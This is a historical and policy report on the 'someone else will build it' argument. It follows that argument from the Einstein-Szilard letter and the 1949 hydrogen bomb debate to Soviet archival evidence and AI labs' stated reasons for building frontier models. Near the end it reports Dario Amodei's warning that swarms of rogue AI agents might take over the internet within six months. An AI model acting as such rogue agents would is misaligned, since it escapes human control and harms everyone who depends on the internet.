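# The "someone else will build it" argument, from the atomic bomb to AI labs

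## The argument as scientists made and opposed it, 1939 to 1950

People who build a technology they think is dangerous often justify the work by saying that if they stopped, a more hostile or less careful rival would build it anyway and have it first. This report calls that reasoning the race argument. Physicists used it about the atomic bomb during the Second World War and about the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and 1950. Companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, give similar reasons today.

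It sounds like a single thought, but it has four premises:

1. A rival can build the thing, and will.
2. It is worse if the rival has it first, or has it alone.
3. Our building it improves the outcome.
4. Our work does not itself speed the rival up.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises are at least roughly true. The last is a matter of degree. Suppose our project brings our own weapon forward by three years and, through leaks or by example, brings the rival's forward by one. We have gained two years on the rival, but the world has the weapon sooner and in two arsenals. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much of the danger comes from the rival and how much from the weapon itself. All four premises also depend on what would have happened if someone had chosen differently, so nobody can check them directly at the time of the choice.

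The argument's strength also depends on who "we" are. For a country, the rival is another state, and usually no higher authority can restrain both. For a laboratory or a company, the rival may be a competitor under the same government, which could restrain both. For one worker, the question is replaceability, or how far someone else would do the same work if she declined. The argument can therefore be sound for a country but poor for a worker. A physicist who says the project will go ahead with or without her has a reason to think that refusing would change little. But joining would then change little too, so she can't easily add that she is needed to win the race.

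The documents from the bomb years are nearly all about countries, although individual scientists wrote many of them.

### Germany as the rival

In the summer of 1939 three Hungarian refugee physicists, Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb. Einstein signed the warning, the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (1939), on 2 August. The letter is cautious, asking only for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action". Its evidence about Germany fills one short paragraph at the end. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and the son of a German under-secretary of state worked at the Berlin institute where, Einstein wrote, scientists were repeating some of the American uranium research. This showed German capability and perhaps interest, but not a German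 bomb project. Einstein did not argue that a German bomb would be worse than an American one, which a refugee from Hitler hardly needed to explain to Roosevelt.

The economist Alexander Sachs delivered Einstein's letter to Roosevelt by hand on 11 October, six weeks into the war. Roosevelt replied eight days later that he had convened a board to investigate uranium (*President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939).

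In March 1940, two other refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb made from uranium-235, the rare light isotope of uranium, would need only a small quantity of it. This brought the weapon within reach of a wartime project. They expected the bomb to kill many civilians and wrote that "this may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country" (quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*). They still recommended starting production, and their reasoning about Germany was more open than Einstein's had been. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) argued that no shelter would protect a population against a German bomb, so "the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb".

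This version of the race argument is hard to fault because it makes such a limited case for the bomb. Britain would need one only if Germany had one, and then only to hold in reserve. Frisch and Peierls also took seriously the chance that British work would help the enemy. They thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had yet realised that a bomb could be made by separating the isotopes, and they insisted on secrecy because a rumour "may set a German scientist thinking along the right lines". They left open what to do with the weapon if Germany turned out not to have one.

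### The dissent of 1945

Later records show that Germany had not come close to building a bomb when it surrendered on 8 May 1945. The Manhattan Project, the American-led bomb programme, was then about ten weeks from its first test. Joseph Rotblat, one of its physicists, had already left. Szilard stayed at the project's Chicago laboratory and campaigned against using the bomb on Japan.

Szilard wanted an American bomb in 1939 because he feared a German one, and the same reasoning led him to oppose using it in 1945. By that summer there was no German bomb to deter, and his main fear had become that American action would speed up the next likely rival, the Soviet Union. A dramatic attack might push the Soviets into a programme of their own. By his later account, he raised this worry in late May with James Byrnes, soon to be President Harry Truman's secretary of state, and found that Byrnes expected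 a show of the bomb to make the Soviets more manageable.

In June, a committee of seven Chicago scientists under the physicist James Franck, with Szilard among them, set out the fuller case in what historians call the Franck Report. They accepted that a rival could build the bomb but denied that building it first would make Americans safe. They forecast that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, however well Washington kept its secrets. That lead could not protect the country for long, they argued, and American industry and population were concentrated in a few dense cities that made excellent targets. They believed that only international control could help, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such control required. The committee warned that the arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration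 that nuclear weapons existed. It proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

Szilard's petition to Truman, in its final version of 17 July, was narrower and more moral. Sixty-nine colleagues signed it with him. They had feared that Germany would attack with atomic bombs and that the only defence might be to counter-attack with the same weapon, but they said Germany's defeat had removed this danger. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had made public the detailed terms he would impose on Japan and Japan had still refused to surrender. They added that a nation that set the precedent of using it might bear responsibility for an era of devastation.

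Teller, by then at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, declined to sign. In his letter to Szilard, he barely used the race argument. He wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience, and that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, not simply out of duty. He saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon, because the more decisive a weapon was, the more surely someone would use it in a real war. He thought the only hope was to get the facts before the public and convince people that the next war would be fatal, and that using the bomb in combat might even be the best way to do this. He also denied that building the bomb gave scientists a right to a voice in its use, a view that is hard to reconcile with his lobbying for the hydrogen bomb four years later.

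### The Super and the Soviet test

The atomic bomb of 1945 was a fission bomb, which got its energy from splitting nuclei of uranium or plutonium. The Super, the name physicists used in the 1940s for the proposed hydrogen bomb, would get much of its energy from fusion. A fission bomb would heat a mass of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. In 1949 nobody knew how to make this work. The likely designs also needed tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that ignites more easily but has to be made in reactors. If someone solved ignition, the size of the explosion would have no natural limit, since adding more deuterium, which is cheap, would make it bigger. American estimates of the weapon's energy ran from 100 to 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

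Physicists had been studying the hydrogen bomb since 1942, but without urgency until 3 September 1949, when an American weather plane flying east of Kamchatka collected radioactive debris. A panel of scientists concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded a fission bomb on 29 August, according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Truman told the public on 23 September. The test was a shock in Washington, although Herbert York, a weapons physicist and former director of the Livermore laboratory, points out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that most atomic scientists had guessed in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years. They took four years and six weeks from the first American test.

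A rival that could build a fission bomb could perhaps build a Super. Within days Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, was drafting a memorandum to his colleagues. He argued that the United States had lost its absolute superiority and that its remaining relative advantage would shrink, so it needed a "quantum jump" in weapons. At Berkeley, the chemist Wendell Latimer reached the same conclusion because he expected the Soviets, who were behind in fission weapons, to try to overtake the United States by going straight to the Super. He partly convinced Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron. Lawrence and his colleague Luis Alvarez flew to Los Alamos to see Teller, who had pressed for the Super for years, and then went to Washington to lobby for a reactor that could make tritium. The physicist Robert Serber, speaking for Lawrence, said that Lawrence would be happy for another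 laboratory to build it. Lawrence was concerned about competition with the Soviet Union, and competition between laboratories played little part in his argument.

The debate that followed was secret and, according to The New York Review of Books, had only a few participants. The AEC sought advice from its General Advisory Committee (GAC), nine scientists and engineers led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Before the committee met, Oppenheimer wrote to the chemist James Conant, a fellow member, that "it would be folly to oppose exploration of this weapon", but he feared that politicians and military officers had seized on it as the way to save the country and the peace.

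### What the advisory committee recommended

Eight members of the General Advisory Committee met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949, and none would endorse a high-priority effort to build the Super. In their report, they nevertheless judged that "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). York stresses this estimate because critics later accused Oppenheimer of making the technical outlook seem worse than it was. Given how little anyone knew in 1949, the estimate was about as favourable as an honest one could be.

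The committee wanted a stronger American nuclear arsenal, though its position is often simplified to opposition to nuclear weapons in general. The first part of its report lists ways to strengthen the arsenal. The members thought too little fissionable material was being produced and wanted the AEC to make studying new plants a high priority, without ruling any out because of expense. They asked for an "intensification of efforts" on atomic weapons for tactical purposes. They also strongly favoured the booster programme, which would use a little fusion fuel to make fission bombs more efficient, provided that tests in 1951 went well. They therefore supported research into thermonuclear reactions but objected to one use of it.

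They disagreed over what to promise. Six of them, including Conant and Oppenheimer, signed a majority annex that recommended renouncing the Super unconditionally. They wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" because its power had no limit. Against the race argument, they said it was by no means certain that the Russians would produce a Super within a decade. If the Russians might succeed, they argued, "our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them". And if the Russians used one, they wrote, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect from its large stock of atomic bombs.

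The first of these replies was weak even then. Ten days later the AEC told Truman that the Russians could probably develop the weapon in about the time the United States would need. The case for restraint depends on the reply about retaliation. If fission bombs can deter a Super, a Soviet monopoly of the Super would not be decisive, and the United States could safely practice unilateral restraint, which means holding back without a promise that rivals will do the same. The majority saw such restraint as a chance of "providing by example some limitations on the totality of war".

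The annex, the majority's formal answer, does not argue that an American programme would speed the Soviets up, which is odd given how relevant the point was. Oppenheimer did believe this, and over lunch on 29 October he told Alvarez and Serber that an American effort would likely cause the Soviet Union to make one too. The engineer Hartley Rowe, another signatory, wrote in December that the project would help the Russians to develop the weapon.

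Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the other two members present, signed a separate annex. It used stronger moral language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but its policy was more conditional. They wanted Truman to declare it wrong to begin such a programme and to invite other nations into a solemn pledge not to develop weapons of this kind. They thought the pledge worth having even without inspectors, because physical means would very probably detect a test by another power, and the United States would still have its atomic stockpile for retaliation. The full committee's technical findings support this proposal. The members had agreed that only an actual test could show whether a design worked, and that many tests might be necessary. A country that broke the pledge could do theoretical work in secret, but it would have to set off a very large explosion to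 be confident of having a weapon.

Glenn Seaborg, the ninth member, was in Sweden, but he had written beforehand that he would need to hear "some good arguments before I could take on sufficient courage" to recommend against pursuing the Super.

### The advocates answer

The AEC split three to two against developing the Super at that time, according to its memorandum of 9 November, which the State Department later published as Lilienthal (1949), *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman*. The majority included David Lilienthal, the chairman, and the physicist Henry Smyth, who noted that a decision to hold back was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean, who sided with Strauss, answered that a public renunciation would "grant to the USSR a potential monopoly". He and Strauss wanted first to approach Moscow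 secretly about international control and, if that failed, to build the Super, provided that the defence establishment agreed.

The longest argument for the Super came from Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In his letter of 21 November, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, he accused opponents of contradicting themselves by calling the Super a new order of destruction while also saying that fission bombs could match it in reprisal. By his figures, it would take about 23 fission bombs to equal a Super that destroyed 150 square miles, and 143 to equal one that destroyed 1,000.

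The contradiction is less serious than he claimed. A weapon can be monstrous and still have little added military value if few targets are large enough for it, and McMahon conceded that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles. Paul Fine, an AEC physicist, calculated in December that Supers, unless very large, would devastate hardly more area than the fission bombs that could be made with the same materials and plants.

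McMahon had a better argument, about who would strike first. An attacker with Supers could use a handful on the big industrial areas, freeing hundreds of fission bombs for air and sea bases, which would cripple the victim's ability to hit back. The majority annex assumed that the American stockpile would survive to retaliate, but McMahon did not. "If we let Russia get the super first", he wrote, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". He also pointed out that some of the people who had rightly predicted an early Soviet fission bomb now thought a Soviet Super might be a decade away.

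He replied to Fermi and Rabi that the United States had insisted since 1946 on strict international controls for atomic weapons, and could hardly accept "a mere paper pledge" for a worse weapon. He granted that the blast of a full test would probably be detectable, but asked what good it would do to know if the Soviets were far ahead by then.

Two days later the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) argued more briskly that Soviet possession of the weapon without American possession "would be intolerable", and that an American decision to abstain would not prevent its development elsewhere. The second claim is probably true, but it doesn't answer Oppenheimer's worry, because an American programme might still bring a Soviet Super closer even if American restraint would not stop one. The chiefs thought they could keep the American effort secret, but McMahon thought that its purchases, reactors and famous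 recruits would inevitably alert Moscow. He did not see this as a drawback, because he believed the Soviets were already working as fast as they could.

Strauss believed much the same. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) wrote that the Soviets certainly knew the principle and that a Russian project begun some years earlier might be "well along to completion". He added that "a government of atheists" was not likely to hold back on moral grounds, and concluded that American renunciation could very easily leave the Soviet government in sole possession of the weapon. If the Soviets were already racing, an American start could not speed them up by much. Nobody in Washington knew whether they were, and the two sides made opposite guesses.

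### Truman decides

By January 1950 the press was reporting the story and Congress was pressing for the weapon. The Joint Chiefs told the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, that they saw no need for a "crash" programme, but they wanted to know at once whether the Super was feasible. On 31 January Johnson, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Lilienthal took Truman a recommendation to proceed. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) announced that the AEC would continue work on all atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb", until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

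Truman's letter to Lilienthal the same day was narrower. In it he ordered the AEC to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible. Acheson's draft recommendation had deferred any decision on production until feasibility was known, but Johnson had that clause struck out that morning. The State Department admitted in its own study that a feasible Super would be hard to stop. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the policy review that Truman ordered along with the weapon, quotes the recommendation's question of whether a programme to test feasibility would prejudge the more fundamental decisions.

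The meeting with Truman lasted less than ten minutes. Truman said the United States should never use these weapons, but Soviet behaviour left no choice except to make them. Lilienthal began to object that the announcement would confirm the country's reliance on atomic weapons as its first line of defence. Truman cut in to say that a quiet examination might have been possible if a senator had not talked about the Super on television, but there was now so much excitement that he had to go ahead.

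## What later records show about the rivals

The scientists of 1939 and 1949 had to guess what their rivals were doing. Historians can now check most of those guesses against German and Soviet records.

### Germany

Germany could plausibly have built a bomb. German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, and the German army was sponsoring uranium research within weeks of the outbreak of war. But Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Germany decided in 1942 not to make a serious effort. A bomb looked several years away, too late for the war the Germans expected to fight, and the project would have used materials and workers that their arms factories needed.

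David Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb, describes one exchange from that year in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what resources he would need. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the physicists weren't serious. Holloway has seen an estimate that the whole German project involved about 1,000 people.

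The Germans also never worked out how much uranium a bomb would need, which Frisch and Peierls had calculated in Birmingham. A British committee developed that calculation into the MAUD report of July 1941, which put the amount at about 25 pounds. The report reached Washington and, through a spy, Moscow, but not Berlin.

The Allies learned how little progress Germany had made toward a bomb only when they reached German scientists' papers. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent an intelligence mission called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read documents that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left in Strasbourg. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one.

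After Germany surrendered, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones. On the evening of 6 August 1945 they heard the BBC report the bombing of Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe it was an atomic bomb. A later bulletin convinced him, but he was still unclear about how much fissile material a bomb would need. The writer Thomas Powers argues that Heisenberg had known all along and hid the answer to keep the bomb from Hitler. Peierls, his former assistant, said he was simply bad at arithmetic. Holloway mentions a third possibility, that Heisenberg wasn't eager for a bomb and so never made the effort to work out the amount. The recordings are good evidence that the German project had not got far, but weaker evidence of why it hadn't.

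The fear of a German bomb was still reasonable in 1939 to 1941. Germany had able physicists and a uranium supply, and Frisch and Peierls had found their result by calculation, which a German group could have done too. Germany had not yet decided against building a bomb, so no spy could have reported that decision. Since a bomb would take years to build, waiting for proof of a German programme might have meant starting too late. The Allies can be faulted more for how long they took to check. The Manhattan Project grew to full size after Germany had given up, and Alsos found the evidence more than two years after the German decision. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote in The New York Review of Books that Roosevelt had acted on a "false fear" of what Hitler might be trying to do.

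By the end of 1944, the few people who knew what Goudsmit had found could no longer use the German threat to justify the work. Everyone else lost that justification when Germany surrendered in 1945. Someone could still have wanted the bomb to end the war with Japan or to strengthen the United States' position against the Soviet Union, but those goals needed separate arguments.

### The Soviet fission bomb

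The Soviet case badly undermines the premise that our work doesn't speed the rival up. The Soviet Union had physicists who could have designed a bomb. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that an explosive chain reaction would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, but the German invasion stopped them from publishing. Their government showed little interest, and the small research project Stalin approved in September 1942 got little priority. American secrecy had already alerted the physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics, inferred a secret project and wrote to Stalin in April 1942, according to a review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. As late as May 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, and Lavrenti Beria, the secret-police chief who oversaw it, were asking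 for only another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

Espionage saved the Soviets much design work. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos and a Soviet spy, told them that plutonium undergoes spontaneous fission, which they could not have measured because they had no plutonium. He also gave them a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

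The pressure on the Soviet project came from the bombing of Hiroshima, which showed that an atomic bomb worked and what it did to a city. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, Stalin signed a decree that turned the project into a crash programme, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the project in 1951, most of them in mining and construction, in a country that had recently lost some 26 or 27 million people in the war. The first Soviet test came 20 months after the government's target date, but years before the date the CIA had thought probable.

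Holloway thinks the Soviet physicists could have built the bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly, and he does not estimate the delay. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the Allies to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it and to treat it as a common danger. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that he began his research "very much of the Niels Bohr view" but later abandoned that view. He now believes that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case, although relations might have been less poisoned if Truman had spoken frankly at the Potsdam conference. If he is right, the Soviet Union would have built a bomb even without the American project, though perhaps years later.

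### The Soviet hydrogen bomb

In 1949 Strauss and McMahon assumed that the Soviets were already racing to build the Super. The best evidence on this comes from German Goncharov, a physicist who worked on the first true Soviet superbomb and later wrote its history from Soviet records. In *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, he writes that intelligence about American work prompted Soviet studies in 1945. In March 1948 Fuchs handed over a detailed description of the American design, and in June the Soviet government ordered scientists to find out whether such a bomb was feasible. That autumn a young physicist, Andrei Sakharov, thought of a different design, the "layer cake", which alternated layers of uranium and fusion fuel. A conference in June 1949 recommended further work, but Beria made no new administrative decision on it until 31 January 1950, the day of Truman's announcement.

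Within four days, a top-level committee took up the hydrogen bomb, and on 26 February the government ordered a "layer cake" bomb with a yield of one megaton (a million tons of TNT). In a covering letter to Stalin, as Holloway paraphrases it, Beria gave the coming American weapon as the reason.

The Soviets were studying the hydrogen bomb in 1949 but had not decided to build it. Strauss had guessed wrong, and Oppenheimer's worry that an American programme would set off a Soviet one looks much better founded. The timing doesn't quite prove Oppenheimer right, though. Holloway attributes Beria's inaction to his preoccupation with the fission bomb, which had to come first. The Soviet weapons laboratory was also recruiting more theorists for the hydrogen bomb in December 1949, before Truman's decision.

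Neither country yet had a design that could work at the scale it wanted. Early in 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam came up with a two-stage design for the United States. A fission bomb goes off at one end of a heavy casing, and its radiation fills the casing and compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel, which then ignites. Designers can make the second charge as large as they like. The layer cake has only one stage, squeezed by chemical explosive, so its yield is limited.

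The table draws on York's chronology in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* and, for the last yield, Atomic Archive's *Joe 6/RDS-37*.

| Date | Country | Event | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1951 | US | Teller and Ulam devise the two-stage design | |
| 1 November 1952 | US | Mike, first two-stage test, fuelled with liquid deuterium | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | US | King, a very large fission bomb | 500 kilotons |
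| 12 August 1953 | USSR | RDS-6s ("Joe 4"), the layer cake | about 400 kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | US | Bravo, two-stage, with solid fuel | 15 megatons |
| March–April 1954 | USSR | Physicists find their own version of the two-stage design | |
| 22 November 1955 | USSR | RDS-37, first Soviet two-stage test | 1.6 megatons |

People who thought Truman had acted just in time used to cite the nine months between Mike and the layer cake. *Sakharov's H-bomb*, a 1990 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the fair comparison is between matching designs, which were three years apart. Goncharov, who is proud of the Soviet record, points out that the layer cake was a deliverable bomb. That is a real advantage over Mike, which was an experimental device, but Mike was more powerful.

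### How the advisory committee's predictions fared

Some of the General Advisory Committee's forecasts of October 1949 held up well and others didn't:

- The members gave a concerted effort better than even odds of producing the weapon within five years. Mike took three years, and Bravo, which engineers could readily adapt for aircraft, took a little over four. The forecast was right, although the design the members had in mind never worked.
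- They expected an explosion some hundreds of times larger than a fission bomb's. Bravo was more than 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.
- They thought the weapon would almost certainly need tritium. RDS-37 used none.
- They warned that it might take many tests to find a workable model. In both countries the first full two-stage device worked, after smaller thermonuclear experiments, and Soviet theorists predicted the yield of RDS-37 to within about 10 percent.
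- They saw no chance that smaller Supers would be an economical alternative to fission bombs. This was wrong, as two-stage warheads of a few hundred kilotons or less later became standard.
- The majority said it was by no means certain that the Russians would have a Super within a decade. They had one in six years. The wording is hard to refute, but it offered more comfort than the facts justified.
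- The majority also said that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one. It didn't, and Truman's announcement seems to have prompted the Soviet decision to build.
- Fermi and Rabi thought another power's test would very probably be detectable. American monitors did recognise the layer cake as partly thermonuclear. The Soviets were less well equipped, and months after Mike they were still unsure what kind of test it had been.

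The majority's central claim, that fission bombs would be retaliation enough, was never tested. Two studies Holloway cites suggest it was too strong. In May 1949 a committee appointed by the Joint Chiefs reported that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. A much later study at the Russian weapons laboratory found that the roughly 1,000 American fission bombs of 1953 could not have won a war, while the thermonuclear arsenal of 1957 could have turned the country into a radioactive desert. But the majority needed the stockpile only to deter an attack, and the prospect of losing 70 cities might have done that.

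### If Truman had held back

York used the test record to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviets had ignored his example. He assumed that the United States would have worked on better fission bombs instead and so would have tested the King fission bomb by November 1952 at the latest. The Soviet layer cake test of August 1953 would then only have brought the Soviets level. It would also have alarmed Washington into a crash programme, which would have had better computers than the real one had in 1950 and results from booster tests to build on. York expected that the United States would have tested a two-stage bomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

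In his "worst plausible" world, the Soviets test their superbomb in November 1955, as they did in reality. One side then leads by a few months, which matters little because it takes years to turn a prototype into a stockpile and the United States had more production capacity. In his "most probable" world, the Soviets have no American tests to show them that a better design exists, and they do not develop theirs until 1957 or 1958, after the Americans. In either case, the King fission bomb would cover the few targets that needed a bomb that large. The physicist Hans Bethe had proposed King as a substitute for the Super. The Soviets developed a comparable fission bomb by mid-1953 but never tested it.

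York wrote before the Soviet records opened, and they change one part of his argument. He thought that Mike had given the Soviets their stimulus, and perhaps even design clues from its fallout. But they didn't know Mike's yield, and Beria responded by demanding every effort on the layer cake they were already building. Bravo was the test that helped them. By early 1954 Soviet theorists had proved that their version of the old American design could not work and had lost faith in a bigger layer cake. They had sketched a two-stage bomb, but planned to compress the second stage with hot gas and doubted that it would work. From Bravo they learned that some efficient method existed, and within weeks they realised that radiation could do the compressing. York's reasoning still holds if Bravo replaces Mike, since neither test would have taken place in his alternative worlds. But the length of the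 delay is uncertain, because the Soviets had begun looking for a two-stage design before Mike, and in January 1954 they lacked only the idea of using radiation to compress the second stage.

Soviet production figures also support York over McMahon, whose first-strike argument assumed that the Soviets would have hundreds of fission bombs to spare. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a third bomb until the end of December 1949, and Holloway estimates that its arsenal was roughly a tenth the size of the American one for most of the 1950s. A lead of a few months in 1955 would not have given the Soviets the force McMahon described.

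Bundy found York "persuasive technically, but not politically". He thought no president could have survived the charge of having stayed out of the race while the Soviets broke through. He believed Truman decided correctly given the choice his advisers presented, but complained that nobody had offered Truman a third option, a ban on thermonuclear tests built on the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed. He did not claim that Stalin would have accepted it. The ban had to come before the first test. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, saw this in early 1952 and urged Acheson to seek a delay, but by then the programme had too much momentum. Bundy was close to these events, having served as secretary of a 1952 panel on arms policy under Oppenheimer, according to another piece in The New York Review of Books.

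Sakharov was sure that Stalin would not have reciprocated if the United States had renounced the superbomb in 1950. In a passage of his memoirs that EncycloSearch reproduces, he wrote that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have dissuaded them. He thought they would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity, and exploited it. Sakharov was a junior physicist in 1950 with no part in the decision, and he was writing decades later, but he knew the Soviet system well and had become a courageous critic of it. An episode from 1945 supports him. Beria sent a physicist to ask Bohr about the superbomb, and Bohr replied that he believed it was unreal, but the Soviet project's leaders did not dismiss their intelligence reports on his word. They would have been just as suspicious of an American renunciation in 1950, especially as the committee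 wanted booster research to continue and Soviet spies might have reported that research. Holloway also doubted that Stalin would have reciprocated, given Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality", according to a summary of Holloway's book at Amok Dispatch.

Sakharov's testimony about what Stalin would have done doesn't refute York, because both of York's scenarios already assume that the Soviets go ahead. York was working out how much danger the United States would then have been in. American restraint could have failed to stop the Soviet bomb and still have added little danger, because American monitors would have detected the tests, the fission stockpile would have deterred an attack in the meantime, and American laboratories could have caught up quickly. Sakharov's testimony does weaken the case for the majority's hope of leading by example and, to a lesser extent, for Bundy's test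 ban.

Even if restraint would have done little harm, it also needed some benefit to be worth choosing. If the Soviets were going to build the superbomb anyway, the main benefit would have been delay. York thought a delay of a few years might have mattered, because Stalin died in March 1953 and Eisenhower and Khrushchev were both more interested in limiting arms than their predecessors had been. He thought the chance that they would have prevented the superbomb was much less than even.

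The archives can't show how long Beria would have waited without Truman's announcement, or when Soviet physicists would have thought of using radiation if Bravo had never gone off. They also contain no Soviet response to a test ban proposal, because Washington never made one.

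## How AI labs' reasons compare with the bomb builders'

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. On 25 May he emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. By December he and Musk had founded OpenAI with several researchers. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

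Altman assumed that a rival could and would build the technology. He didn't explain why Google would be a worse owner, or ask whether a new competitor would make Google hurry. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and put out a chatbot within four months. Google had been working on AI for years, so OpenAI didn't create its rival, but it seems to have sped up Google's release of AI products to the public.

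### Anthropic's case for the frontier

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company argued that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need to work with them. It also took seriously the risk that its work would speed up other developers. It had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and released it only once the gap with other public models had narrowed. In the constitution it wrote for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic called its position a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

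The bet depends mostly on the premise that our building it improves the outcome, and Anthropic relies on a stronger version of that premise than the bomb builders did. Lawrence was happy for another laboratory to build the reactor he wanted, since the tritium would be the same. Anthropic claims that its models are safer because of how it makes them, and that by setting an example it presses other companies to make theirs more safely too. It calls this strategy the race to the top.

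The same month, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) described humanity's passage to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on.

In February Anthropic applied this reasoning to its own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 had committed it to pause if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

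The General Advisory Committee's majority could recommend unilateral restraint in 1949 because they counted on the American stockpile of fission bombs to deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb. A company that stops training new models has nothing comparable to fall back on, and on Anthropic's theory it also loses its influence over the other labs. Still, every lab can use Kaplan's reasoning. If each drops its promise because the others are moving ahead, the labs together create the evidence that each of them cites.

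### Amodei asks for a slowdown

By September, Amodei (2026) was himself calling for restraint, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He had become convinced of this over the preceding months, partly because AI had advanced so fast since the summer. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports his warning that swarms of rogue agents might take over the internet within half a year.

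This is compatible with Amodei's view in January that powerful AI is inevitable, because something inevitable can still be delayed. York made the same distinction when he asked what a few years' delay of the superbomb might have been worth. Amodei also kept the race argument. He called it reckless to build AI too fast, but wrote that a decision not to build it would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He says a full pause would have to bind China.

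Altman and Musk both responded favourably. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) was more critical in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted slowed and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei could be right about the risks, but his commercial interest is a good reason to have someone else set the pace. Karpf also rejects the premise of inevitability, since regulation changes what is profitable for companies to build.

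In October Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised Anthropic's response to a backlash over a leaked AI safety bill. Amodei replied with a list of nine decisions that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said the race to the top works only if the company practising it is at the frontier. His clearest example was Anthropic's Mythos class of models. The company had them in February but let only a small group of partners use them, for cyber defence, until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks and released them generally. Amodei wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

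Mythos is good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for caution. But the race to the top also needs other companies to follow, and one of Amodei's own examples counts against that. He said that Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse are strict enough that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company, so at least some competitors have found it profitable to be less strict.

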